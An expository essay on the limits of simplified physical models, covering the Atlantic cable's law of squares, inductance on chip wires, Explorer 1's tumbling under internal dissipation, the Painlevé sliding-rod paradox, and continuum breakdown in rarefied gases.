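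He then sent dots at a steady rate and measured the ripple in the received current as a percentage of the maximum current. Through 1,500 nautical miles, 65 dots a minute gave a ripple of 2.5 per cent. The battery and galvanometer added as much resistance as another 160 nautical miles of cable. Allowing for that, the law of squares predicts the same ripple through 1,802 nautical miles at 46 or 47 dots a minute. Jenkin measured 2.7 per cent at 46. When he plotted the ripple against the dot rate times the length squared, his readings from three lengths, the longest 2,192 nautical miles, all fell on one curve, the same one Thomson had calculated from theory.

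The diffusion equation was less accurate for the gradual rise of the current after a single connection. It fitted the beginning of the rise, but the real current approached its maximum much more slowly than predicted. Jenkin attributed much of the difference to the gutta-percha, whose resistance rose by more than 60 per cent while the battery was connected, and thought that coiling the cable might explain some of the rest. The equation worked so well for a steady stream of dots because the dots kept the gutta-percha in a nearly constant state.

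Jenkin's experiments also show why Whitehouse's pulse counts were a bad guide to how fast a cable could carry words. Regular dots were visible through 2,192 nautical miles at 40 a minute. Real messages mix dots, dashes and pauses, and each signal starts from whatever current the previous ones left. Jenkin estimated that an operator using ordinary hand signalling would have to stay below ten dots a minute to avoid confusion. Whitehouse had sent regular reversals of current. In October 1856 he and the engineer Charles Bright passed up to 270 pulses a minute through 2,000 miles of underground line, and Samuel Morse, who watched, wrote that this had settled all doubts. When they tried the actual cable the following summer, Morse reported twenty words in sixteen minutes.

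"Delay" had come to mean the time to a first detectable current, the time to a given fraction of the final current, the shortest spacing of regular pulses, or the shortest spacing of legible ones. These are close enough on a short line that nobody needs to separate them, but on a 2,000-mile cable they differ by large factors, so measuring one could not refute a prediction about another.

Thomson had overstated his case too. He had applied the law of squares to the Black Sea line's working speed as if retardation alone had set it. In November 1856 he calculated that the line should have managed about 100 words a minute, twenty times its actual speed, and blamed the shortfall on badly chosen and badly adjusted instruments. The factor of thirty-six was sound, but he had applied it to the wrong number. His new estimate for an Atlantic cable of ordinary thickness was 17 letters a minute, or just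 under three words. Jenkin gives the speeds achieved in 1858 as 1.1 words a minute with a relay and 2.4 with Thomson's galvanometer. Whitehouse declared that Thomson had conceded everything. He had a fair point about whether such a cable could earn money, but he was still wrong about how retardation grows with length.

### Thick wires, thin wires and bad copper

Thomson's equation also explains why three insulated wires are not equivalent to one thick wire. Three identical wires side by side have a third of the resistance of one and three times the capacitance, so RC stays the same. As the theory predicts, Whitehouse found no improvement from using two or three wires in his first experiments, in 1855. The only explanation Thomson suggested for the near-doubling Whitehouse found in 1856 was that the battery might have run down faster.

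A single thick wire behaves differently because its capacitance depends only logarithmically on the ratio of the insulation's outer diameter to the copper's diameter. The cable laid in 1858 had a copper strand about 0.084 inches across inside gutta-percha 0.375 inches across. Tripling the copper's cross-section without changing the outer diameter would have raised the capacitance by 58 per cent but cut the resistance to a third, so the delay would have fallen by almost half.

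Even Michael Faraday made this mistake in January 1857, when he told a meeting of engineers that a larger wire needs more electricity to charge it and so delays the signal more. A larger wire does need more charge, but he had left out the resistance. That July the Atlantic Telegraph Company published a booklet stating as a principle that thin conductors carry signals faster. By then the factories had already made the cable. Hunt attributes its design to a committee of three businessmen, none of them a cable engineer, who cared mainly about strength, cost and a quick start. Whitehouse had preferred a version with slightly more gutta-percha, which he expected to be faster. Thomson, by then a director, knew that more copper would help but accepted the thin cable as all the company could afford.

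The company had also specified its conductor by weight, as if all copper were alike. In early 1857 Thomson measured samples from several manufacturers and found that the best conducted nearly twice as well as the worst. A cable with a wire 1/21 of an inch thick made from the best copper could do more telegraphic work than one with a wire 1/16 of an inch thick made from the worst, even if the second had thicker insulation. "Copper wire of this size" had been an adequate description for most purposes, but it was not adequate for a wire thousands of miles long. Thomson persuaded the board to require a conductivity test for the extra cable it ordered that autumn, and the supplier charged £42 a mile instead of £40. The company had to use the old cable, more than 2,000 miles of it, as it was.

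### Why the 1858 cable failed

The cable carried its first messages in August 1858 and had effectively failed by early September. In the popular account, Whitehouse destroyed it. According to a University of Glasgow exhibition page, he insisted on using his own instrument instead of Thomson's and burned out the cable with several thousand volts. *Brief story of the first transatlantic cable* (Eremenko, 2021) gives a similar account, in which the company's advisers raised the voltage because signalling was so slow.

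Hunt describes a cable that was already faulty before Whitehouse applied high voltage to it, though he thinks Whitehouse probably made matters worse. Whitehouse used induction coils five feet long, which produced more than 10,000 volts, judging by their sparks. Cyrus Field, the American promoter, had promised investors a working telegraph within a year. Whitehouse later testified that when he asked for three months to test samples, Field answered "Pooh, nonsense". Half of the finished cable then lay in the sun at Greenwich during a heatwave, which melted the gutta-percha along many miles of it. Workers replaced the worst stretches, but where the insulation had softened, the copper could sink to one side and leave only a thin layer covering it. The company kept the cable in open sheds over the winter because the water tanks built to store it leaked. The cable was repeatedly cut and spliced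 for Whitehouse's experiments, and in June 1858 a storm at sea threw it about and kinked it.

Signals from Newfoundland reached Ireland more strongly than signals going the other way, and a simple lumped model explains why. Hunt takes a fault ten miles from the Irish end, with the same resistance to earth as ten miles of cable. Current arriving from Newfoundland splits equally between the fault and the last ten miles of cable, so half of it reaches Ireland. Current leaving Ireland divides between the fault and nearly 2,000 miles of cable, and only about one part in 200 continues to Newfoundland.

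Whitehouse became convinced that the fault was in the harbour, but he had no standard resistances with which to locate it. His favourite instrument measured the weight that a pulse of current could lift with an electromagnet. The reading depended on resistance, capacitance and leakage together, and he could not separate them. Against orders, he had a section of cable in the harbour replaced, but this brought no lasting benefit. Thomson had argued from London that a serious fault so near the shore was impossible. Whitehouse had posted tapes that looked like relay recordings, and too little current would have got past such a fault to work his relays. But an operator had marked the tapes by hand, while a colleague watched the spot of light on Thomson's galvanometer and called out its movements. Thomson's later resistance tests put the fault 200 to 400 miles out to sea.

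The board dismissed Whitehouse on 17 August, mainly for disobedience, and the cable failed about two weeks later under Thomson's care. The official inquiry into this and other cable failures concluded, as quoted by PBS, that the causes "might have been guarded against had adequate preliminary investigation been made". The cable failed because its insulation gave way, a problem separate from the slow signalling that the law of squares explains.

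### When a signal travels as a wave

Thomson's equation leaves out inductance. With inductance L and leakage through the insulation G, both per unit of length, the same derivation gives what Eremenko calls the telegraph equation:

∂²u/∂x² = LC ∂²u/∂t² + (RC + GL) ∂u/∂t + RGu

Oliver Heaviside developed the theory of cables from this fuller equation. If L and G are zero, it reduces to the diffusion equation. If R and G are zero, it is the equation of a wave that travels at speed 1/√(LC) without changing shape.

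Whether signals of frequency f diffuse or travel as waves along a well-insulated line depends on the dimensionless number 2πfL/R. When it is small, signals diffuse, and different frequencies travel at different speeds and fade at different rates, which blurs a pulse. When it is large, signals travel as waves that weaken with distance but largely keep their shape. For the 1858 cable, assuming pure copper and counting only the magnetic field inside the insulation, the number reaches 1 at roughly 3,000 Hz. Telegraph operators sent a few pulses a second at most, so the number was only about a thousandth and Thomson could neglect inductance. Telephone engineers had to include it because speech contains frequencies of hundreds and thousands of hertz.

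### Wires on a chip

Eremenko recalls a friend at a chip company who started asking him about heat and telegraph equations. The friend's "cable" was about a hundredth of a millimetre long, but so thin that he had to treat it as long. Thin wires have high resistance, and the law of squares applies to them as it did to the Atlantic cable. For a chip wire with 400 ohms of resistance and 1 picofarad of capacitance in each centimetre, RCℓ² is 0.4 nanoseconds at 1 cm and 1.6 nanoseconds at 2 cm. Designers often break such a wire into shorter pieces with amplifying gates between them. If the 2 cm wire is split into four 5 mm pieces, each has an RCℓ² of 0.1 nanoseconds, for a total of 0.4 nanoseconds plus the gates' own delays.

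By the late 1990s, signals on chips were switching fast enough for inductance to matter as well. In *Figures of Merit to Characterize the Importance of On-Chip Inductance*, Ismail, Friedman and Neves (1999) asked which wires had to be modeled with inductance, and found two separate reasons a designer might leave it out.

One is that the wire is short. A wave needs a time 2ℓ√(LC) to travel to the far end and back. If the driving signal takes longer than that to rise, the reflections merge into the rising edge and the response looks the same as it would without inductance. The other is that the wire is long. A wave shrinks as it travels, by a factor of e over a distance of (2/R)√(L/C). Beyond that length the reflections return too weak to matter, and the wire behaves like Thomson's cable. Inductance is therefore important only for lengths between the two limits, where t_r is the rise time:

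t_r / (2√(LC)) < ℓ < (2/R)√(L/C)

The table gives the limits for two wires that differ only in their inductance. Both have the resistance and capacitance above and a rise time of 0.25 nanoseconds.

| | L = 100 nH/cm | L = 10 nH/cm |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.40 cm | 1.25 cm |
| Upper limit | 1.58 cm | 0.50 cm |
| Lengths at which inductance matters | 0.40 to 1.58 cm | None |

Ismail and colleagues checked both cases by simulating the full line alongside a chain of five sections containing only resistance and capacitance. The simpler model was accurate at every length with the lower inductance, but with the higher inductance it was accurate only for short and long wires and wrong in between. The limits are not sharp, and the lower one assumes that the transistor driving the wire is no stronger than one matched to the wire.

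Most validity limits are one-sided, so the model works as long as the part is small enough or the Biot number is low enough. Here, an engineer who tested the simpler model on a 1 mm wire and a 5 cm wire would find it accurate for both, and could reasonably but wrongly rely on it for a 1 cm wire. Testing the extremes is a good check only when the error grows steadily from one end of the range to the other.

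The range also depends on the signal's rise time, which the transistors affect. It disappears when the rise time exceeds 4L/R, whatever the capacitance. For the wire with lower inductance, 4L/R is 0.1 nanoseconds. If faster transistors cut the rise time from 0.25 to 0.05 nanoseconds, inductance starts to matter in the same wire at lengths between 0.25 and 0.5 cm. A designer who kept the old model because the wiring was the same would get wrong results without any warning.

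Ismail and colleagues proposed that design software use the two limits to pick out the wires that need the fuller model. Today, the software that calculates circuit values from a finished layout typically gives most wires only resistance and capacitance. Designers request inductance for the wires where they expect it to matter, such as clock lines, wide power-supply wires and radio-frequency circuits. Calculating it for every wire would take a lot of computation, because inductance is a property of a complete current loop and the return path may run through many other wires.

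## Two failures of the rigid body: Explorer 1 and the sliding rod

A rigid body cannot bend, so it cannot turn motion into heat by bending. Ignoring the energy that real bodies lose this way is usually harmless, because stiff parts bend very little and lose very little energy. For Explorer 1, the first American satellite, ignoring it led to a definite prediction that proved wrong within two hours of launch. Rigid-body theory fails differently for a rod sliding on rough ground, where its equations can have no solution or more than one.

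### Why the spin looked safe

The US Army launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. The satellite was a cylinder 6 inches (15 cm) across and, according to NASA, 80.75 inches (205 cm) long, with four flexible wire antennas extending sideways. *Explorer 1* (Gruntman, 2004) explains that the rocket's upper stages had to spin because some of them were clusters of motors that never produced quite equal thrust. The satellite stayed attached to the last motor and kept spinning about its long axis at 12.5 turns a second. *Effects of Energy Dissipation on the Free Body Motions of Spacecraft* (Likins, 1966) puts the rate at about 11. The engineers had worried about how such a fast spin would affect a miniature tape recorder, and they removed it. Rigid-body theory gave them no reason to worry that the satellite's parts might change its spin.

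A body's moment of inertia about an axis measures how hard it is to change its rotation about that axis, and it grows as the mass lies further out. Every body has three perpendicular principal axes, which include the axes of greatest and least inertia. For a pencil, the axis of least inertia runs along the lead. Leonhard Euler worked out in the 1750s how a free rigid body turns. If I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the three moments of inertia and ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃ the rates of turning about the three axes, then

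I₁ dω₁/dt = (I₂ − I₃) ω₂ω₃

and two more equations follow by rotating the numbers. Suppose the body spins at rate S about axis 1 and a knock gives it small values of ω₂ and ω₃. Dropping products of small quantities and combining the other two equations gives

d²ω₂/dt² = [(I₃ − I₁)(I₁ − I₂)/(I₂I₃)] S² ω₂

If I₁ is the largest or the smallest of the three, the bracket is negative, and ω₂ oscillates without growing. If I₁ lies in between, the bracket is positive and ω₂ grows exponentially. Explorer 1 was spinning about its axis of least inertia, so its spin was stable by this test.

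"Stable" here means only that the wobble does not grow; it does not die away either. Likins points out that when simplified equations give this result, they do not show whether the motion is stable under the full equations. For a perfectly rigid body, the stability of the spin can be shown separately, using conservation of energy. But a real body conserves energy only approximately, so a very weak effect can determine whether the wobble shrinks or grows.

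### Where the energy went

Within Explorer 1's first orbit, its long axis was sweeping out a cone with a half-angle of about 60 degrees. Observers worked this out from the rise and fall of the satellite's radio signal.

The explanation needs only two quantities. The angular momentum, H = Iω, cannot change unless something outside the body twists it. The rotational energy is ½Iω², which can also be written as

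T = H²/2I

For a given H, spin about the axis of least inertia therefore has the most energy, and spin about the axis of greatest inertia has the least. Forces inside the satellite can't change H, but they can turn energy into heat. A body that keeps losing energy this way moves towards steady spin about the axis of greatest inertia, where its rotational energy is the lowest possible for that H.

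When the satellite's long axis tilts by an angle θ from the direction of H, a part H cos θ of the angular momentum lies along the axis and a part H sin θ lies across it. Explorer 1's moment of inertia was about 75 times larger crosswise than lengthwise. Adding the two energies and dividing by the starting energy T₀ gives

T/T₀ = cos²θ + (sin²θ)/75

At 60 degrees this is 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26, so the satellite had lost 74 per cent of its rotational energy. At 90 degrees, when it was turning end over end, it had lost 98.7 per cent. With H unchanged and the inertia 75 times greater, its rotation had slowed from 11 turns a second to one turn in about seven seconds.

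Most of the energy was lost in the antennas. While the satellite spun perfectly about its long axis, a constant outward force kept each wire straight. Once the axis began to cone, each wire was also subject to a force along the satellite's length that reversed direction during every turn. The wire bent back and forth, and internal friction turned some of the motion into heat. The frequency of this force happened to be close to a natural frequency of the antennas, which made them bend more. An analyst named Wells modelled each antenna as a damped pendulum, using damping measured in tests, and the model matched the satellite's observed behaviour reasonably well.

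He also showed that the cone widens exponentially while it is narrow. The bending is proportional to θ, so the rate of energy loss is proportional to θ². By the formula above, the total energy lost so far is also proportional to θ² for small angles. θ must therefore grow at a rate proportional to itself, which makes the growth exponential. The physics paper *Entropy and Frenesy* (2026) classes this as a dissipation-induced instability, in which friction makes a steady motion unsteady, although one would expect friction to steady it.

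### A small loss, fifty thousand times

Explorer 1 turned about 50,000 times during that first orbit. Losing 74 per cent of the energy over that many turns is an average loss of 0.0015 per cent a turn. If the engineers could have compared the satellite with rigid-body theory over a single turn, they would have found the theory almost perfect.

The later Explorers came close to an experiment on the effect of the antennas. Explorer 2 had the same antennas but never reached orbit. Engineers removed them for Explorer 3, launched on 26 March. Its cone started at less than 10 degrees, doubled in about a day, and reached 60 degrees after a week. This was roughly a hundred times as long as Explorer 1 took. Other details of the design may have changed, but a factor of a hundred is hard to explain without the antennas. Explorer 4 was also close to tumbling after eight to ten days. Friction in joints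 and flexing of the structure were enough to produce the same outcome, but more slowly. Over days, outside torques could also turn the direction of H by as much as 10 degrees a day, so the assumption of a fixed H became less accurate too.

Efroimsky, Lazarian and Sidorenko (2002) state in *Complex rotation with internal dissipation* that the rigid-body theory of free rotation works only over times short enough for the energy loss to be negligible. This limit includes a duration, unlike the limits for lumped circuits and cooling potatoes. For Explorer 1, the theory worked for only minutes. It stays useful for far longer for bodies that lose energy very slowly, such as the asteroid Toutatis, which is still tumbling.

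Small effects can therefore matter, but most do not build up like this one. A perfectly springy antenna could have bent just as far on every turn and returned all the energy, so no loss would have accumulated. Friction only removes energy, and nothing in the satellite restored it. When a model treats a quantity as exactly constant but the real system keeps losing it, how long the loss continues matters as much as how fast it happens.

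### The rule nobody had stated

Under the major-axis rule, a free body that loses energy internally ends up spinning about its axis of greatest inertia. The argument for it takes a few lines, so Likins expected to find it in some older book. He searched and concluded, with evident reluctance, that nobody had formulated the rule before satellites flew.

Several people had come close to stating the rule. In 1876 Kelvin, the William Thomson of the Atlantic cable, found that a water-filled top was stable if flattened and unstable if elongated. Likins regards this as a different problem because the top stood on a support. Galdi (2017), in *Stability of Permanent Rotations and Long-Time Behavior of Inertial Motions*, treats it as the same phenomenon and calls it a cornerstone of the subject. In 1885 the Russian scientist Nikolai Zhukovsky argued that a body with a cavity full of viscous liquid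 must end in steady rotation, but his statement, as quoted in *Inertial Motions of a Rigid Body with a cavity* (Galdi, Mazzone and Zunino, 2014), does not specify the axis. Physicists also knew that a molecule with a given angular momentum has the most energy when it spins about its axis of least inertia. Likins's conclusion holds for the rule as a general statement about free bodies, but all the ideas behind the rule had already been published.

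Ronald Bracewell, a radio astronomer at Stanford, put them together before Explorer 1 flew. He had been tracking Sputnik 1, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, and described the expected behaviour in duplicated notes for his students. In a 1965 letter to Likins, he traced the idea to galaxies. Gas clouds moving up and down through a rotating galaxy collide and lose energy, while those circling in its plane collide less, so the gas settles into a disc. As he put it, "friction damps out degrees of freedom not contributing to the angular momentum". He and Owen Garriott published the rule for satellites in *Nature* in September 1958, more than seven months after Explorer 1's launch.

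University of Houston's *Moment of Inertia*, a radio script by John Lienhard based on a 1985 lecture by Likins, gives a more dramatic version. In it, Bracewell telephones the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built the satellite, but security staff refuse to let him speak to the engineers. The script adds that an RCA engineer named Landon had described the instability in unpublished laboratory notes in 1957, and that Bracewell worked out from Sputnik's signals that Sputnik was turning about its axis of greatest inertia. Likins's own 1966 report says that Sputnik 1 gave no measurable evidence of the effect, and it does not mention a telephone call. The call may well have happened, but the 1966 report is the safer guide to what anyone knew at the time.

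Either way, the knowledge was available in a neighbouring field, astronomy. An astronomer would hardly model a galaxy as a rigid body, so Bracewell already took friction into account. The mathematical solution for rigid-body rotation was complete and elegant, and nothing in it showed that friction was missing.

### Designing around it, and an exception

Once engineers knew the rule, many designed satellites to follow it. *Modeling And Simulation Of Prolate Dual-Spin Satellite Dynamics* (2008) notes that most early dual-spin satellites, which have one part spinning and another held steady, were squat for this reason. A squat satellite spinning about its short axis already has the least energy possible, so friction helps by removing any wobble. Designers even added friction. Syncom, an early communications satellite, carried a straight 7-inch tube, 30 per cent full of mercury that sloshed only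 when the satellite wobbled.

The rule applies to a body whose shape hardly changes and which has no moving machinery inside. A 1968 memorandum, *Stability of Attitude Motion of an Orbiting Vehicle Containing a Gyrostat*, found that a rotor spinning inside a spacecraft can make rotation about the axis of least inertia stable. A deformable body can also lose energy by changing shape in a way that raises its inertia. The Soviet satellite Kosmos 142, launched in February 1967, consisted of four 15-metre rods in a cross, with an instrument container jointed at right angles to them. The planners wanted it to turn in the plane of the cross twice a second. While it was still gaining speed, the force on the container overcame its lock, and the container folded down towards that plane. Efroimsky and colleagues attribute this to the same principle that tipped over Explorer 1. A similar craft, Kosmos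 259, turned at less than one revolution a second in 1968 and kept its shape.

### A repair that breaks Newton's laws

Engineers can know a satellite's final spin without knowing how long the satellite will take to reach it. In the 1960s they could not fully model every joint, wire and fuel tank, so they used a shortcut called the energy-sink model. It treats the satellite as rigid and adds an imaginary device that drains energy without moving or pushing on anything.

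The calculation is iterative. Each pass uses the current angle θ to compute how a rigid satellite would move over one cycle. It then uses that motion to find the forces on the flexible part, and from those forces, the energy it would lose. Subtracting this loss from T and applying the energy formula gives the θ for the next pass.

Likins admits that the sink changes the satellite's motion without exerting a force, which violates Newton's laws. He also admits that the method uses the solution to Euler's equations, which implies constant energy, while assuming that the energy falls. He defends the method because over any one cycle the real motion is very close to that of a rigid body with the same H and T. This is a separation of time scales, since coning takes seconds while the energy drains over hours.

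The energy-sink shortcut works when the part that loses energy moves only slightly, but it can be badly wrong when a lot of mass moves. One example is a ring-shaped tube of mercury meant to damp a satellite's wobble. An energy-sink analysis published in 1960 gave 14 seconds as the time for the wobble to shrink by a factor of e. In 1963 one of the same analysts included the forces that the mercury exerts on the satellite and found that the time could be as long as 17 minutes. Near resonance, the estimate rose from a few seconds to 37 seconds. Likins calls the comparison "somewhat sobering" and concludes that designers have to test such dampers. For a damper made of a mass on a spring, by contrast, an energy-sink calculation agreed well with a full computer solution.

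He also shows that the major-axis rule itself can fail in theory. In one example, a rigid body sits in a cavity inside another, joined to it by a viscoelastic material, and both bodies have the same ratio of lengthwise to crosswise inertia. The two can then cone together without stretching the material, so no energy is lost and the coning can continue indefinitely. In another example, two spring-mounted pistons can slide only symmetrically along the axis of a spinning cylinder. Steady coning pulls on them with a constant force, so they move to new positions and stop, and the energy loss ends while the cylinder is still coning.

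An engineer could add both flexibility and friction to a rigid model of Explorer 1 and still predict that it would spin safely, if the friction didn't act on a motion that coning keeps going. Real solids can deform everywhere, so some part always keeps flexing. Likins admitted that his general argument for the rule was not a proof. Galdi later proved it for a rigid body with a liquid-filled cavity, showing that rotation about the axis of least inertia is unstable and rotation about the axis of greatest inertia is stable, with small disturbances dying away exponentially.

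### A rod that cannot move

Explorer 1's equations had a solution, but in 1895 the French mathematician Paul Painlevé began publishing simple examples in which the equations for a rigid body with friction have none. Painlevé himself said that Jellett had found the problem before him. *The Painlevé paradox in contact mechanics* (Champneys and Várkonyi, 2016) surveys the subject.

The best-known example is a uniform rod of mass m and length 2ℓ, sliding with its lower end on the ground. The rod makes an angle θ with the ground, and its lower end leads, with the rest trailing above and behind. The ground pushes up on the lower end with a force N and, by the usual law of dry friction, backwards with a force μN, where μ is the coefficient of friction. The ground can't pull on the rod, so N can't be negative. The lower end also can't go below the surface.

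The upward acceleration of the sliding end is

a = b + pN/m

where

b = ℓ(dθ/dt)² sin θ − g

p = 1 + 3cos²θ − 3μ sin θ cos θ

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, and b is the acceleration the lower end would have without the ground. The number p combines three effects of the ground's push. The push lifts the whole rod, which gives the term 1. It also turns the rod so that the lower end rises, which gives 3cos²θ. Friction turns the rod the other way and drives the end into the ground, which gives the last term. If friction is strong enough, p is negative, and pushing up on the rod makes its lower end accelerate downwards.

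Setting p = 0 and dividing by cos²θ gives the friction at which this begins:

μ = (tan θ + 4/tan θ)/3

The threshold is 1.67 at 45 degrees and falls to its minimum of 4/3 at about 63 degrees, where tan θ = 2. The table gives the force needed to keep the rod's end on the surface when the rod is at that angle and sliding without turning, so that b = −g.

| Friction μ | p | Force N needed, in rod weights |
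|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 1.3 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 1.5 | −0.2 | −5 |

In the last row, no motion satisfies the equations. The ground would have to pull the rod down with a force of five times its weight, which it can't do. The rod can't lift off either, because without a force from the ground its end would accelerate downwards.

If the rod is turning fast enough, b is positive and the equations have two solutions. With μ = 1.5 and b = +g, the end could lift off with N = 0, or it could stay on the ground with N equal to five times the weight, because that force would cancel the end's upward acceleration. The equations don't determine which happens.

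### Is the friction realistic?

Most materials have coefficients of friction well below 1, though Champneys and Várkonyi mention values of up to 2 for rubber on rubber. The paradox can still occur at lower values, because the threshold of 4/3 is specific to a uniform rod. Moving mass towards the middle makes the rod easier to turn and lowers the threshold. If the radius of gyration, which measures how far the mass lies from the centre, falls from 0.58ℓ to 0.35ℓ, the threshold drops to about 0.75. It tends to zero as the mass gathers at the centre.

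Robot arms and chalk both judder when pushed across a rough surface. Walter Lewin, who performed the two-voltmeter demonstration, is known for drawing dotted lines on a blackboard by pushing the chalk so that it hops. Champneys and Várkonyi report work showing that such hopping can arise from the paradox. A more detailed friction law does not generally remove the problem, since analysts have also found it with different coefficients for sticking and sliding.

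*Le canard de Painlevé* (2017) recounts a proof by Génot and Brogliato that a rod with a valid motion can't slide into the region where no valid motion exists. It sticks or lifts off first. For a uniform rod with μ above about 1.54, however, a narrow range of starting motions leads to the one point where b and p are both zero, and there the rigid-body equations no longer predict its motion. A rod can also start in the region with no valid motion if a person or a computer program places it there.

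Champneys and Várkonyi call the paradox a failure of the theory rather than a puzzle about the real world. A real rod always does something, and to work out what, we have to put back some of the physics we left out when we assumed it was rigid.

### Letting the contact give a little

Hogan and Kristiansen (2016), in *On the regularization of impact without collision*, keep the rod rigid but let the contact behave like a very stiff spring with a damper. The end of the rod can now sink slightly below the surface, to a small negative height y. While it does, the ground pushes back with

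N = −ky − c dy/dt

where k is the stiffness and c the damping, and N is zero whenever this would be negative. The position and speed of the end now determine N, so there is always exactly one force and one motion.

This example uses the rod from the last row of the table, with μ = 1.5, and gives it a mass of 100 grams, a sliding speed of 1 metre a second, a contact stiffness of 10⁸ newtons per metre and no damping. The rod's end sinks a little and the ground pushes back. Because p is negative, the push drives the end deeper, which increases the push. The force grows by a factor of e about every 70 microseconds, and friction grows with it, until friction stops the sliding in less than half a millisecond. Once the end stops, friction only has to hold it in place and no longer has to equal μN. The ground's push can now lift the end, and the compressed contact throws it into the air at about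 0.13 metres a second.

The rod has behaved as if it had hit something, although it was already touching the ground. Mechanics researchers call this an impact without collision. Lecornu had proposed such a jump long before to resolve the paradox. Hogan and Kristiansen derive it from the spring and damper, so it need not be a separate rule.

The repair adds two numbers to the rigid model, the contact's stiffness k and its damping c. The stiffness mostly affects how large the contact force becomes. In the example the force peaks at roughly 400 newtons, or 400 times the rod's weight, and a contact a hundred times stiffer would make the peak ten times larger. The damping affects how fast the rod's end leaves the ground. With five times the critical damping, it leaves at about 3 millimetres a second instead of 130. This dependence remains however stiff the contact is, so "perfectly rigid" is not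 a complete description of the rod, even as a limit.

The rigid equations allowed two motions, but in the softened model the end's downward speed at first contact determines which one occurs. For the same rod with b = +g and no damping, the dividing speed is about 0.7 millimetres a second. The end lifts off at lower speeds, and the rod jams and jumps at higher ones. The dividing speed shrinks as the contact stiffens, so for a very hard contact the result depends on a motion too small for most experimenters to control. Champneys and Várkonyi say the paradox marks points of extreme sensitivity. They add that softening leaves two ambiguities unresolved even for a single contact in a plane, and that almost nothing is known about bodies touching along a line or over a patch.

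Robot simulators have to handle many contacts at once and cannot stop when the equations have no solution. MuJoCo, which many robotics researchers use, makes every contact soft. It lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart at a rate the user chooses, usually over hundredths of a second. It finds all the contact forces together by minimising a function that has only one minimum, so it always returns exactly one motion. Its contacts are hundreds of times slower than the stiff one in the example, so it can take steps of milliseconds instead of microseconds. However, objects sink a little into the floor and can creep down slopes where friction should hold them. Soft contact is a sensible choice for a robot learning to walk, although a program that searches for high scores may find ways to exploit these errors.

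### Contradictions are easier to catch

When the rigid-body model fails for Painlevé's rod, anyone checking the results can notice, because the model gives a negative force from a surface that can only push. The number p shows where this will happen, and it can be calculated from the angle, the friction and the distribution of mass, all of which are already in the model. The model has no equivalent check for Explorer 1, because Euler's equations do not include the rate at which its antennas lost energy, just as the lumped cooling formula does not include the potato's conductivity. The model predicted a steady spin, and nothing in that result looked wrong until radio signals from orbit contradicted it.

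The rod's equations also give unreliable answers before they contradict themselves. At μ = 1.2 the force needed is about 6 times the rod's weight, and at μ = 1.3 it is 25 times. Both are valid solutions with p above zero, but few engineers know a coefficient of friction to within 8 per cent, so neither figure is very reliable. Softening the contact removes the impossible forces but not this sensitivity. A simulator with the wrong damping will show the rod hopping off the ground at a plausible speed, and the user won't be able to detect the error by looking for a negative force.

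## Gases and liquids at small scales

Engineers who simulate thin or very fast gases expect the fluid equations to fail in parts of many flows, so their software calculates a breakdown parameter to identify where the model in use is unreliable. These parameters work for many flows, but they fail to identify the region just ahead of a strong shock wave, where the fluid equations are wrong. By contrast, the fluid equations still work for water in channels a few nanometres wide, even though their usual justification no longer holds there.

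### From colliding molecules to fluid equations

Physicists describe a gas by its velocity distribution f, the number of molecules at each place and time that have each velocity. It changes according to the Boltzmann equation:

∂f/∂t + v·∇f = Q(f)

The left side accounts for molecules travelling from place to place, and Q accounts for collisions. Collisions change the velocities of individual molecules but conserve their total mass, momentum and energy. Multiplying the equation by a molecule's mass, momentum or energy and summing over all velocities therefore removes Q and gives conservation laws for the density, velocity and temperature of the gas.

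The conservation laws also contain the stress and the heat flux, which are the momentum and heat that random molecular motion carries through the gas, and the laws do not determine either of them. Caparello, Pareschi and Rey (2025), in *Hierarchical dynamic domain decomposition for the multiscale Boltzmann equation*, show how the standard Chapman–Enskog expansion fills the gap. It assumes that frequent collisions keep f close to the Maxwellian M, the bell-shaped distribution of a gas in equilibrium:

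f = M(1 + Kn g₁ + Kn² g₂ + …)

Here Kn is the Knudsen number, λ/L, where λ is the mean free path and L is a length typical of the flow. With M alone, the gas has no viscosity and conducts no heat, and the conservation laws become the Euler equations. Including g₁ makes the stress proportional to the velocity gradient and the heat flux proportional to the temperature gradient. For gas sliding in layers, with velocity u and temperature T varying with height y,

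stress = −μ du/dy, heat flux = −κ dT/dy

where μ is the viscosity and κ the thermal conductivity. The conservation laws with these two formulas are the Navier–Stokes equations.

A molecule keeps its momentum for about one mean free path, λ, before it collides, so the stress at a point depends on the gas velocity about that far away. The Navier–Stokes formula uses only the slope of the velocity at the point, so it is accurate if the slope hardly changes over a distance λ. Adding the second-order term g₂ gives the Burnett equations. Shao, Wang and Xu (2026) point out in *Learning a generalized Navier-Stokes model beyond the continuum regime* that these equations are unstable, which limits their use in simulations.

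*Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* (Xiao, Schotthöfer and Frank, 2022) gives the usual four bands of Knudsen number. The table adds an example of each, with mean free paths from the US Standard Atmosphere of 1976.

| Band | Range of Kn | Example | λ | Kn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum | Below 0.001 | 1 m vehicle at sea level | 66 nm | 0.00000007 |
| Slip | 0.001 to 0.1 | Air at sea level in a 1 µm channel | 66 nm | 0.066 |
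| Transitional | 0.1 to 10 | 1 m vehicle at 100 km altitude | 14 cm | 0.14 |
| Free molecular | Above 10 | 1 m satellite at 200 km altitude | 240 m | 240 |

The Knudsen numbers of the channel and the vehicle at 100 km are within about a factor of two, although the vehicle is a million times larger. The boundaries between flow regimes are conventions. Shao and colleagues, for example, put the boundary between the continuum and transitional regimes at a Knudsen number of 0.01.

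### Letting the gas slip

Engineers normally assume that the gas touching a wall moves with the wall. But the molecules arriving at a stationary wall last collided about one mean free path away, where the gas was moving, so the gas next to the wall has some average velocity of its own. James Clerk Maxwell proposed a correction in 1879:

u at the wall = ((2 − α)/α) λ du/dy

Here α is the fraction of molecules that the wall re-emits in random directions instead of reflecting them as a mirror reflects light. If α is 1, solving the Navier–Stokes equations with this condition for pressure-driven flow between two plates gives a flow rate 1 + 6Kn times the no-slip value. In the 1 µm channel this factor is 1.40, so assuming no slip would underestimate the flow by about 29%.

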